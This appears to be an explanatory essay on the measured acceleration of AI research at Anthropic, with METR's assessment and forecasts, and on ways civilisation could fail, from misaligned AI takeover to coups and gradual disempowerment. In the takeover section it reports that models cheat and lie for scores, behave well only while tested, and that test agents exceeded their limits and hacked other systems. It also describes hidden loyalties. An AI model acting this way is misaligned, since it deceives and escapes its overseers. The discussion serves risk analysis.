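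Staff give much higher estimates of their own gains. In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That is twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that people put little effort into their answers. One employee's gain also differs from a speed-up of the whole company.

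Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains what an earlier figure of a fourfold productivity gain would mean if taken literally. Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI and giving it up for technical staff who did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. The author considered such a gain very unlikely.

A survey that METR (2026) published in May produced lower estimates. Participants said that AI tools had made them three times as fast, at the median, but had raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. METR expects such a gap, since people can work faster on things that matter little. In retrospect, participants put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025, and they expected 2.5 times for March 2027. METR sees tentative reasons to doubt even these answers. That same month, METR (2026) criticised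 a staff survey that Anthropic had used in a February risk report. The reviewers objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and pointed to earlier METR research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best evidence on the overall pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work ran from 12 August to 29 October and occupied the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time employees. METR took no payment but could use Anthropic's models free of charge. The team held about 15 interviews and examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, staff surveys and Anthropic's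 spending on AI agents.

According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times that rate. Their conclusion applies only to well-specified tasks.

The main public support for the claim that AI development is accelerating comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks (standard tests for AI) into a single scale. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

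The estimate depends on the method used to analyse the benchmarks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 for different methods, and 1.4 when the calculation includes models from other developers. A value of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. Bot Mutiny reports that METR has two possible explanations for the 1.4. The figures for Anthropic's earlier models may be too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR also warns that the index favours tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Either would make the acceleration look larger than it is.

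The case for acceleration depends heavily on models that the public has never used. Anthropic finished training three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) concedes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. He thinks the internal models rule this out.

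METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI now accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Interviewees said that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting human researchers, and that there were some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. Humans are therefore still involved in every cycle of AI self-improvement.

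The doubled pace is hard to reconcile with the Slack polls. In Jones's research equation, the pace of progress varies with the amount of research labour raised to the power λ. If labour rose twelvefold and the pace only doubled, λ would be about 0.28, so most of the extra labour would have been wasted. The returns to research, λ/β, would then exceed 1 only if β, the measure of how fast ideas get harder to find, were below 0.28. More likely, the polls are much too high, and some of the extra work may not have paid off yet. But taken together, the two numbers point to strong bottlenecks, which weakens the case for citing both as signs of an explosion.

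Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report of about 100 pages. It removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including a detailed description of the data and the analysis of bottlenecks. METR could disclose only that this had happened and whether its findings depended on the missing material, as some do. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, replied that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. His full statement appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Even full publication might not have settled the matter, because METR found that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

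### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic had given a lower figure in an August risk report, writing that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had also become less confident in that judgement because its most concrete tests had begun to "saturate", meaning that the models scored too high for the tests to measure further improvement. In September, according to thezvi, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in the technical document for its Claude Opus 5.5 model.

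These figures mostly measure different things from METR's. Anthropic compared its current pace with the pace it would have had without AI, whereas METR compared the current pace with an earlier one, whatever the cause of the change. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate, which is below Anthropic's factor of 2. The August report also dealt with models up to mid-July, while METR included models that Anthropic trained between then and October. Infobae gives this as METR's reason for arriving at 1.9 when Anthropic had reported 1.7 for a recent model, Haiku 5.5.

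METR and Anthropic still disagreed about how to describe a speed-up close to a factor of two. METR had also read the private version of the August report. Brinsa says that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded the public report understated the acceleration overall.

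The wording matters because Anthropic has tied safety commitments to such thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. McCandlish said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where the company stands against its safety policy.

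### When would the speed-up feed itself?

A single doubling of the pace of AI progress would leave it fast but steady. An intelligence explosion requires each round of better AI to raise the pace again by enough to keep the process going. *The economics of recursive self-improvement*, a July 2026 paper by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, examines this condition. Chan and colleagues, who cite the paper, conclude that the gains from automating AI research were not yet large enough to trigger an explosion, but that newer systems were probably getting close.

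Full automation would greatly expand the research workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at about today's running costs, a single leading developer would have enough computing power to run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands these companies now employ. Even if efficiency only kept improving at its present pace, that workforce would grow a hundredfold within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

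Whether such growth would overcome diminishing returns depends on r, the returns to research, which is the ratio λ/β in Jones's equation. In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from historical data on three subfields of AI research, with central estimates from 1.2 to 1.9. Since all of these are above 1, progress would speed up after full automation. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at these levels and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would reach ten times today's within about a year and a half.

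Small changes in r can shift that date by years. In the simple growth model, the pace reaches ten times its starting value after nine-tenths of the time to infinity has passed. Suppose that β is 1, so the growth exponent equals r, and that the initial rate would triple efficiency in a year if it held. The tenfold pace then arrives after about eleven months if r is 1.9, and after about four years if r is 1.2. Chan and colleagues call the uncertainty in r substantial, and the estimates come from a period when people did the research. These times are also measured from full automation, so the calculation doesn't apply if AI systems take over nearly all the research but never all of it.

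### Frictions outside the equation

Chan and colleagues consider four frictions, of which r captures only diminishing returns. The others are shortages of computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that take a long time no matter who runs them.

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu asked whether more research labour could make up for a fixed supply of computing power. Chan and colleagues infer from the limited data that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. For example, if a useful test always needs 1% of the computing power of a full run, and full runs grow tenfold while the supply for experiments stays fixed, a company could run only a tenth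 as many tests, however many AI researchers it had.

Nobody knows whether experiments have to grow like that. Small tests don't always show what works at full scale, but researchers already extrapolate some results from very small models, and better methods of extrapolation might be among the first things that AI systems doing research find. The companies could settle the question by disclosing how they divide their research spending among people, computing power for experiments and computing power for running those AI systems.

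Data is less of an obstacle in some fields than in others. The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers get round this by having models attempt problems and learn from the attempts that succeed. The same method can work for much of AI research, because a program can test a change and measure the result, whereas a biologist may have to wait for cells to grow. An explosion could therefore begin in AI research and reach biology much later.

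Tasks that AI cannot yet automate limit how much it can speed up AI development. In Thorstad's example, a tenth of the work remains, so the limit is a tenfold speed-up. If a hundredth remained, the limit would be a hundredfold. The pace therefore depends on how quickly the remaining share shrinks. In a theoretical model from July 2026, Tom Davidson and colleagues found that an explosion can happen despite such bottlenecks if automation of both software and hardware research advances fast enough. Chan and colleagues know of no data on which tasks will stay difficult to automate or how much they would slow progress.

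Among the slow processes, long training runs matter most. Developers can partly avoid the wait by repeatedly improving an existing model after its main training. More efficient training would also shorten the run needed to reach a given level. Anthropic finished training its three internal models in July, in August or September, and in September or October, so a new model arrived every month or two. Because training runs can overlap, these dates don't show that Anthropic could train a model, learn from it and start on a better one within two months.

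METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, computing power or data would stop further progress in the following twelve months. However, the team changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as more information came in, and it isn't confident in its current view. Outsiders can't see that analysis, so they have little reason to be more confident than METR.

### The forecasts after METR's report

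Five days after METR published, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, brought its expected date for automated AI research forward to 2027. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts when what the group calls a superhuman AI researcher will exist. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than have the best human team in the world without AI. Every member of the group now expects this in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

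This group has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. *AI 2027*, the scenario it published in April 2025, described an intelligence explosion in 2027. By August 2026 its members expected events to take longer, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress among them, gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The group reads METR's report as implying that AI alone has made AI progress 1.7 times as fast, which is five months ahead of the original scenario. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large by November 2026 was under 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the group's model.

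Several methods support the new date.

| Method used by Lifland and colleagues | Date for a superhuman AI researcher | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of improvement in research judgement | July or September 2027 | Leaves out any further speed-up from automation |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 | Staff may report too much |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much work it has automated | Late 2027 | Leaves out any further speed-up from automation |
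| Extend the research gain from each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 | Date shifts with assumptions about how much automation there was a year ago |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 | The model had considered such a speed-up very unlikely |

The agreement among these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they draw on overlapping data from a single company. If Anthropic's index or its staff overstate the gains, several of the dates would shift together. The last method's model also gave less than a 4% chance to an event that then happened. The model may be wrong, and keeping only the runs that fit the event doesn't correct it. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong but reached no strong conclusions. If they also require the model to match a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May,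 its dates become later.

Forecasts from other sources tend to be a little later. Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extended Anthropic's automation figures and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI can complete months-long research projects by mid-2028. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028, though a company's target is weak evidence of when it will succeed.

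The strongest support for slower forecasts is the difference between tests and ordinary work. In March 2026 Parker Whitfill and colleagues reported that many AI-written changes that pass SWE-bench, a popular programming benchmark, would not be good enough to merge into the real software. GPT-6's failures on OpenAI's debugging problems fit the same pattern. On this view, progress on tasks with clear answers could double while progress on open-ended research hardly changes, and a company would have to automate open-ended research before it could dismiss its researchers. METR's report doesn't rule this out, because its main estimate covers only well-specified tasks.

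Repeated tests on unsolved problems from the companies' own research would help to decide between these views, provided that outsiders choose the problems and judge the answers. If 2027 is the right date, success on these problems should rise within months, and rise faster with each new model. Another year of benchmark scores would help less. If Anthropic's pace stayed at twice the old rate, the next twelve months would bring as much progress as two years did before. If the pace climbed steadily from twice to four times the old rate, they would bring about 2.9 years' worth. One could barely distinguish these outcomes with an estimate as imprecise as METR's present one, which has an interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

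Comparing Anthropic's automation figures with its pace of progress could provide a sharper test. If outside raters confirmed that Claude's share of the research had risen from a quarter to three-quarters, but progress was still only twice as fast as before, the frictions would be strong and the forecasts for 2027 would look doubtful. If the pace rose along with Claude's share while computing power grew no faster than before, the feedback loop would be working much as its proponents describe.

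## In what ways could a civilisation fail to come through it?

A tenfold speed-up in AI research could leave a civilisation richer, healthier and still in charge of itself. The threshold claim therefore depends on the premise of divergence, which is that some of the possible outcomes are disasters. People who argue about "doom" often mean different disasters.

### Four kinds of failure

Extinction means no humans remain. In a collapse, most institutions and most of the economy disappear, but survivors may rebuild. The Black Death killed roughly a third to a half of Europe's people within about five years, and Europe recovered. A collapse is decisive for civilisation only if the survivors never recover.

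Humanity could also survive but lose control of its future. Paul Christiano helped invent the method of training chatbots on human feedback and later headed safety at the US government's main AI agency. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, defines an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and are in charge, as humans are today. Anyone who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but he would consider a takeover the end of human self-determination even if everyone lived.

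Lastly, people could keep control but still live under a bad political order, such as a worldwide dictatorship.

Some people don't consider even human extinction a failure. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports overhearing people in San Francisco say it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better replaced them. She doesn't think many people hold this view.

A civilisation could align superintelligent AI and still fail, because the system's owners may want to use it to rule everyone else. Of the five main routes to failure, only the first requires misaligned AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, rejects the all-or-nothing view held by many people who expect superintelligence. They believe that humanity permanently loses power if alignment fails, and that aligned AI solves the remaining problems if it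 succeeds.

### Losing control of misaligned AI

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares made the best-known case for this route in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Nobody writes the aims of a modern AI system by hand. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system scores well, and many different aims could produce the same scores. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving descendants but produced people who use contraception and calorie-free sweeteners.

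An AI system could achieve almost any aim more easily if it had more resources and nobody switched it off. A system far more capable than people would win a conflict with them over resources or over being switched off. Developers would therefore have to get the aims right before building the first such system, because they would have no second try.

On this argument, a superintelligent system could destroy civilisation without malice. Singal notes in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that people who make the argument often use the example of a "paperclip maximizer", a machine whose only aim is to make paperclips and which would use up everything else, including us, to make more. Such a system would understand what its makers had meant, but would still act on the aims it had.

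MacAskill and other critics think the comparison with evolution is misleading. AI developers can choose training examples, look inside the systems they produce and test them before release, none of which was possible in evolution. They also build a long series of systems, so they can learn from the mistakes of weak ones. A system with slightly wrong aims might also prefer a safe bargain with people to a risky rebellion.

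The reply is that lessons from weak systems apply to strong ones only if both fail in the same way. A system that can recognise a test can behave well until the test is over. Christiano says that current training already produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. In 2026, AI agents under test at leading companies exceeded their assigned limits and broke into other organisations' systems. Chan and colleagues warn that if such systems do the AI research, they could "poison" the development of their successors, while the people who might have noticed lose the expertise to do so.

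The psychologist Steven Pinker objects to the idea of superintelligence itself. He argues that intelligence is not a quantity of power that can keep rising. In his view, any intelligent system solves some problems well and others badly, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replies in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that they will eventually pass humans, which he says is all his argument needs.

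That answers Pinker's doubt about the word but not his point that experiments take time at any level of intelligence. However, this limit would protect people from some threats more than others. Christiano expects AI systems to have advantages in hacking, politics and persuasion, robotics and new weapons. New weapons may need a lot of physical testing, but hacking needs very little.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that disaster is nearly certain, but that follows only if every step in their argument almost always holds, and the critics give good reasons to doubt this. The risk would still be serious if each step held only fairly often, and the critics have not shown otherwise.

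### Weapons that arrive before defences

In 2019 Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks us to imagine that physics had allowed anyone to make an atomic bomb from household materials. No government could have policed every home, and a technology cannot be uninvented.

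According to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, if technology keeps developing, people will eventually gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of over half the world's economic output for more than a decade. The hypothesis applies only while the world stays in its present condition, with limited policing, weak global governance and a great variety of human motives.

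Motives matter because the more people are able to make such a weapon, the more likely it is that one of them will use it. Suppose each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year. With a thousand people, the chance that somebody uses it that year is about 0.1%. With a million, it is about 63%. AI could cause such an increase by giving ordinary people expert help, without making anyone more violent.

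One objection is that AI would help defenders too. In computer security, it may help them as much as it helps attackers. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) describes how AI systems found critical flaws in core parts of the internet in October 2026, and how disclosing these flaws became part of an urgent effort to strengthen software worldwide. Chan and colleagues expect attack and defence to keep pace in such largely digital fields, since both can move at the speed of AI.

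AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies and spreads itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person after another. An outbreak that doubles every three days grows a thousandfold in a month. In January 2020 Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, and American regulators authorised it eleven months later, so instant design would have shortened the wait by only about 1%.

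Making a weapon also takes more than knowing how. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists in the 1990s, but its attempts at biological weapons failed. AI might add patient expert advice, so the sect's failure is less reassuring than it once was. Still, the asymmetry between attack and defence is mainly one of time. Protective equipment, clean indoor air and early detection all work against new viruses if people put them in place beforehand. A pandemic would also probably leave survivors, so it is more likely to cause collapse than extinction.

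### A seizure of power by a few people

Would-be dictators have always needed helpers, who can refuse. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to take over the state, but elite troops refused to storm the parliament building in Moscow, and the coup failed within days. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this check by doing the work of soldiers and officials.

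One person or a small group could use AI to seize power in at least three ways. The head of a government or a company could build an AI workforce that obeys that person rather than the law. Someone could secretly make AI systems loyal to them before other people, including the armed forces, adopt those systems. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan, hack and design weapons better than anyone who might resist.

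Anyone trying to seize power with AI would face several obstacles. Rival companies and states have capable AI of their own, and Chan and colleagues think the spread of AI could help preserve checks on power. Armies have good reason not to hand weapons to systems whose loyalty they can't verify. Outside experts could also look for hidden loyalties before anyone deploys a system.

Davidson and his co-authors argue that an intelligence explosion could turn a lead of months into an enormous one, and that military competition would push states to automate their forces before they can check the AI systems thoroughly. If each generation of AI trains the next, a hidden loyalty in one system could pass to all its successors. Coup plotters wouldn't have to control the whole army, since small forces have carried out many successful coups while everyone else waited to see who would win.

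This route requires fewer assumptions about machines than the first, because people have wanted absolute power throughout history. But the plotters would need AI that reliably obeyed them. Progress on alignment therefore reduces the danger of an AI takeover, but it increases the danger of a human takeover unless there are controls on whose orders the systems follow.

### War over a decisive lead

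Chan and colleagues suggest that an intelligence explosion could turn a state's modest military lead into a decisive one, and that its rivals might threaten or take pre-emptive action. The political scientist James Fearon explained in 1995 why such a shift in power can cause a war that both sides would rather avoid.

Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100 points, and each would lose 10 by going to war, whoever won. Today each would win half the time, so each expects 40 points from fighting. Next year AI will let one of them win nine times in ten. The stronger state would then expect 80 points from a war and the weaker state none, so the stronger state would never accept a settlement that gave the weaker one more than 20. The weaker state does better by attacking today, when it can expect 40. A permanent even split would give each state 50, which is better for both than war, but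 nothing would stop the stronger state from breaking that agreement once it had its lead.

The early nuclear period is somewhat reassuring. Only the United States had atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it did not attack the Soviet Union, although von Neumann was among those who favoured a preventive war. Today's nuclear powers could also retaliate from submarines, and better software alone does not remove that threat. Those who worry about this route reply that AI might in time help to locate submarines or stop missiles. A government might also act merely because it believed AI was about to make this possible.

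In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states would sabotage any rival AI project that came close to dominance, and that the expectation of sabotage would deter everyone from trying. For this to work, states must agree on what counts as too close. Since outsiders cannot check how fast even one company's research is going, governments could easily misjudge a rival's progress and attack too early or too late.

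In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026), Christiano says that if a company held back very powerful systems for safety, the systems or the techniques for building them could well leak. If a second government stole such a system, the leader's lead would shrink, which would weaken the motive for a pre-emptive war, but the second government would then have a machine that nobody may be able to control.

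Even a full nuclear war would probably not kill everyone. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine after smoke blocked the sunlight. Whether the survivors could rebuild is uncertain. Recovery from the Black Death is a poor guide, because the plague left farms and the climate intact.

### Losing control by degrees

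In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could lose control without a rebellion, coup or war. Economies and states serve people fairly well partly because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so both must keep these people reasonably content. If AI did the work, earned the money and fought the wars, human wishes would matter less, even if elections and laws stayed in place.

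States that live on oil revenue suggest how this might happen. Because they depend less on taxing their citizens, many are less answerable to those citizens. Kulveit and colleagues add that the losses would reinforce one another. For instance, a company that no longer needed workers could use its wealth to lobby for laws that suited its machines.

This could happen even if people's AI systems were aligned. A million systems, each faithfully helping its owner to compete, may all push in a direction that none of the owners wants. People would have some defences, because they would still own property and vote, and could tell their systems to protect their interests. Pensioners do little paid work and still have great political influence, but that may be because they live among workers who expect to retire themselves. With AI, everyone could lose economic importance together. Aligned AI could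 also help people notice the drift and agree on how to stop it, and of the five routes, this one leaves the most time for correction.

In the autumn of 2026 people in the AI industry began to argue publicly about whether the companies expect such an outcome, or even want it. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, told an audience at Harvard in October that the industry had largely accepted a future in which AI increasingly controls companies and governing bodies. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that people shared this "silent consensus" because they thought such a future was inevitable, not because they thought it was good, and he urged his listeners to reject the consensus.

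Some people think rule by a benevolent AI would be good, or at least better than the alternatives. An employee of a large AI company told Teslo that this wasn't his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other option after superintelligence and feared extinction more. Scott Alexander has described several versions of a "handover". In the one he seems to favour, people first satisfy themselves that a godlike AI is fully aligned, then let it arrange the world as it sees fit. Teslo asks how anyone could be sure the AI was benevolent, and when most of humanity would have agreed to this.

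The argument peaked on 25 November. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) cited unnamed sources who said some Anthropic employees agreed that humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compare this to driverless cars, saying it makes sense for people to drive less if the statistics show that machines drive more safely. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

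Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as saying that society should never give up "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security. He argued in a post, reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, that the case against autocracy "applies word for word" to government by AI. He thought critics were confusing AI that governs with AI that does particular jobs, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug.

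The public evidence that Anthropic plans a handover is weak. It consists mainly of anonymous accounts, selected remarks and an old company slide, and several of the loudest critics work for competitors. But Amodei's distinction doesn't fully answer Kulveit and colleagues, who argue that many sensible decisions to delegate can add up to a loss of control that nobody chose. In *AI #197*, thezvi makes a similar complaint about the whole industry: "'Handover is not the plan' is not a plan." Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* objects that a truly democratic process would begin by asking the public whether to build such machines at all.

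OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the reason is that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control. Such limits would help most against a sudden takeover. They would do less to prevent gradual disempowerment, because AI could still replace people by being cheaper, even if it were no cleverer.

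### Why the estimates run from under 1% to 50%

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In it, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who had excellent records on short-range questions, worked on the same questions for months. They forecast alone, then argued in teams, with rewards for persuading others. AI Impacts, a research project, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences, and its 2023 survey drew 2,778 responses. Christiano gives only his own judgement, and says that no quantitative model or comparable class of past events exists to support a number.

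| Who | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the tournament | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| AI experts in the tournament | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Researchers in the AI Impacts survey | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% (median) |
| Researchers in the AI Impacts survey | The same, because people cannot control AI | 10% (median) |
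| Christiano | AI takeover, if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can | About 50% |

The estimates differ partly because the questions differed. Christiano's estimate includes a takeover that most people survive, while the tournament's does not. His 50% also assumes that developers take no extra care. He hopes the real figure is much lower, but expects the risk to stay exceptionally high even with realistic policies.

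Estimates also depend on how the question is worded. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers asked about disasters caused by people's inability to control AI gave a higher median probability than those asked about all disasters AI could cause, even though the second group of disasters includes the first and so can't be less probable. Different people answered each version, but the mismatch suggests that many had no settled estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute found an even larger effect among the general public. When it asked for odds and gave examples of rare events, instead of asking for a percentage, the typical estimate of extinction risk fell from a few per cent to less than one in ten million.

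Selection also affects these estimates, because people who fear AI are more likely to study its dangers, and people who study them hear more reasons for fear. Teslo reports that many people in San Francisco put the risk of extinction at 10% or more, but that is an impression from conversations, not a survey. Some statements give no number. Evan Hubinger, who leads safety work at Anthropic, wrote in September that he and others earnestly believe AI could kill everyone, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*.

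Yet the tournament participants answered the same questions and still disagreed after months of debate. Superforecasters tend to start from how often similar things have happened, and humanity has never gone extinct. The experts gave more weight to arguments that AI is unlike anything before it. Neither approach has a track record on events of this kind. The institute later found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome to which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. But participants who had forecast the near future well were about as worried about extinction as the rest.

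Waiting will not settle the matter quickly either. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom thezvi quotes, summarises Christiano as giving a one-in-three chance that, without any slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year. Suppose another forecaster says 1%, and a year passes with no slowdown and no such superintelligence. Christiano gave that outcome a 67% chance and the other forecaster 99%, so the odds that Christiano is the better guide should fall by only about a third. If companies do slow down, the forecast goes untested, because it assumes they don't. In *AI #194*, thezvi compares this to Nate Silver's forecast for the 2016 American election, which gave Donald Trump a real chance when others gave him about 1%. A Clinton victory would have reduced Silver's credibility only slightly.

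Well-informed people who have thought about the risk for months rarely put it at zero, though their estimates can't establish whether it is closer to 1% or 30%. Even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% implies about 30 million expected deaths in a population of eight billion.

### The silent sky

The galaxy contains billions of planets that might support life, but astronomers have found no sign of another civilisation. The economist Robin Hanson proposed in the 1990s that some step between dead matter and a civilisation spreading through space must be extremely hard, and called it the Great Filter. If that step lies ahead of us, our prospects are poor.

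The astronomer Michael Garrett suggested in The Conversation in 2024 that the filter could be artificial superintelligence. A civilisation may develop AI well before it settles other planets, and while it is confined to one planet, a war between autonomous weapons could destroy it. He estimates that a technological civilisation typically lasts under 100 years, roughly the time from 1960, when humans became able to send signals between the stars, to the estimated arrival of superintelligence in about 2040.

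The number of civilisations alive at any time is the rate at which they appear multiplied by how long they last. If a new one appeared in our galaxy every 20 years and lasted 100, there would be five at a time, too few to find easily. If each lasted a million years, there would be 50,000. Early destruction by AI would therefore explain why we haven't detected any others, but the calculation isn't evidence that it happens. Garrett's estimate of how long civilisations last is based only on ours, which is still alive, and relies on a forecast of when it will end.

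The main reply is that an AI which destroyed its makers would often survive them. If it kept gathering resources, as the paperclip maximizer would, it should be easier to detect than they were. A spacecraft travelling at a hundredth of the speed of light could cross the galaxy in about ten million years, which is less than a thousandth of the galaxy's age. Garrett avoids this problem by supposing that the AI systems perish in the war too. That would have to happen nearly every time, because a single survivor that kept expanding could spread across the galaxy. So the silence does not support the fear that an expanding AI will replace humanity, and if anything it is slight evidence against this happening often elsewhere.

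We may not need a filter ahead of us to explain the silence. In 2018 Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord pointed out that people usually estimate the number of civilisations by multiplying single best guesses for quantities that are uncertain by many powers of ten. In their toy example, a galaxy has 100 billion planets, and life on each must pass nine hurdles, each with an unknown chance of success between 0 and 20%. Using the average of 10% for every hurdle gives 100 civilisations. But when they drew each chance at random from its range, about a fifth of the simulated galaxies were empty. With ranges that reflect what scientists know about the origin of life, they found a substantial chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

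## What would a fast transition demand of institutions?

People could handle many of these dangers by trial and error if they had enough time, as they did with cars, medicines and electricity. A fast transition would take away most of that time. AI research might go ten times faster, but elections would still come every few years and courts would still need time to hear evidence. The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020 and got a ruling in August 2024. Diplomats negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention for over a decade before it came into force in 1997.

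The European Union's AI Act is a good test case. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT came out, and the draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added some during the negotiations and gave companies time to comply. The Commission could start enforcing these rules in August 2026, a little over five years after the proposal. If AI had been advancing at ten times today's pace, that interval would have held about fifty years of progress at today's pace, as if officials in 2026 were starting to enforce a law drafted in the 1970s. Even at double the pace, which is METR's estimate for Anthropic, it would have held more than ten years of progress.

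### A century in a decade

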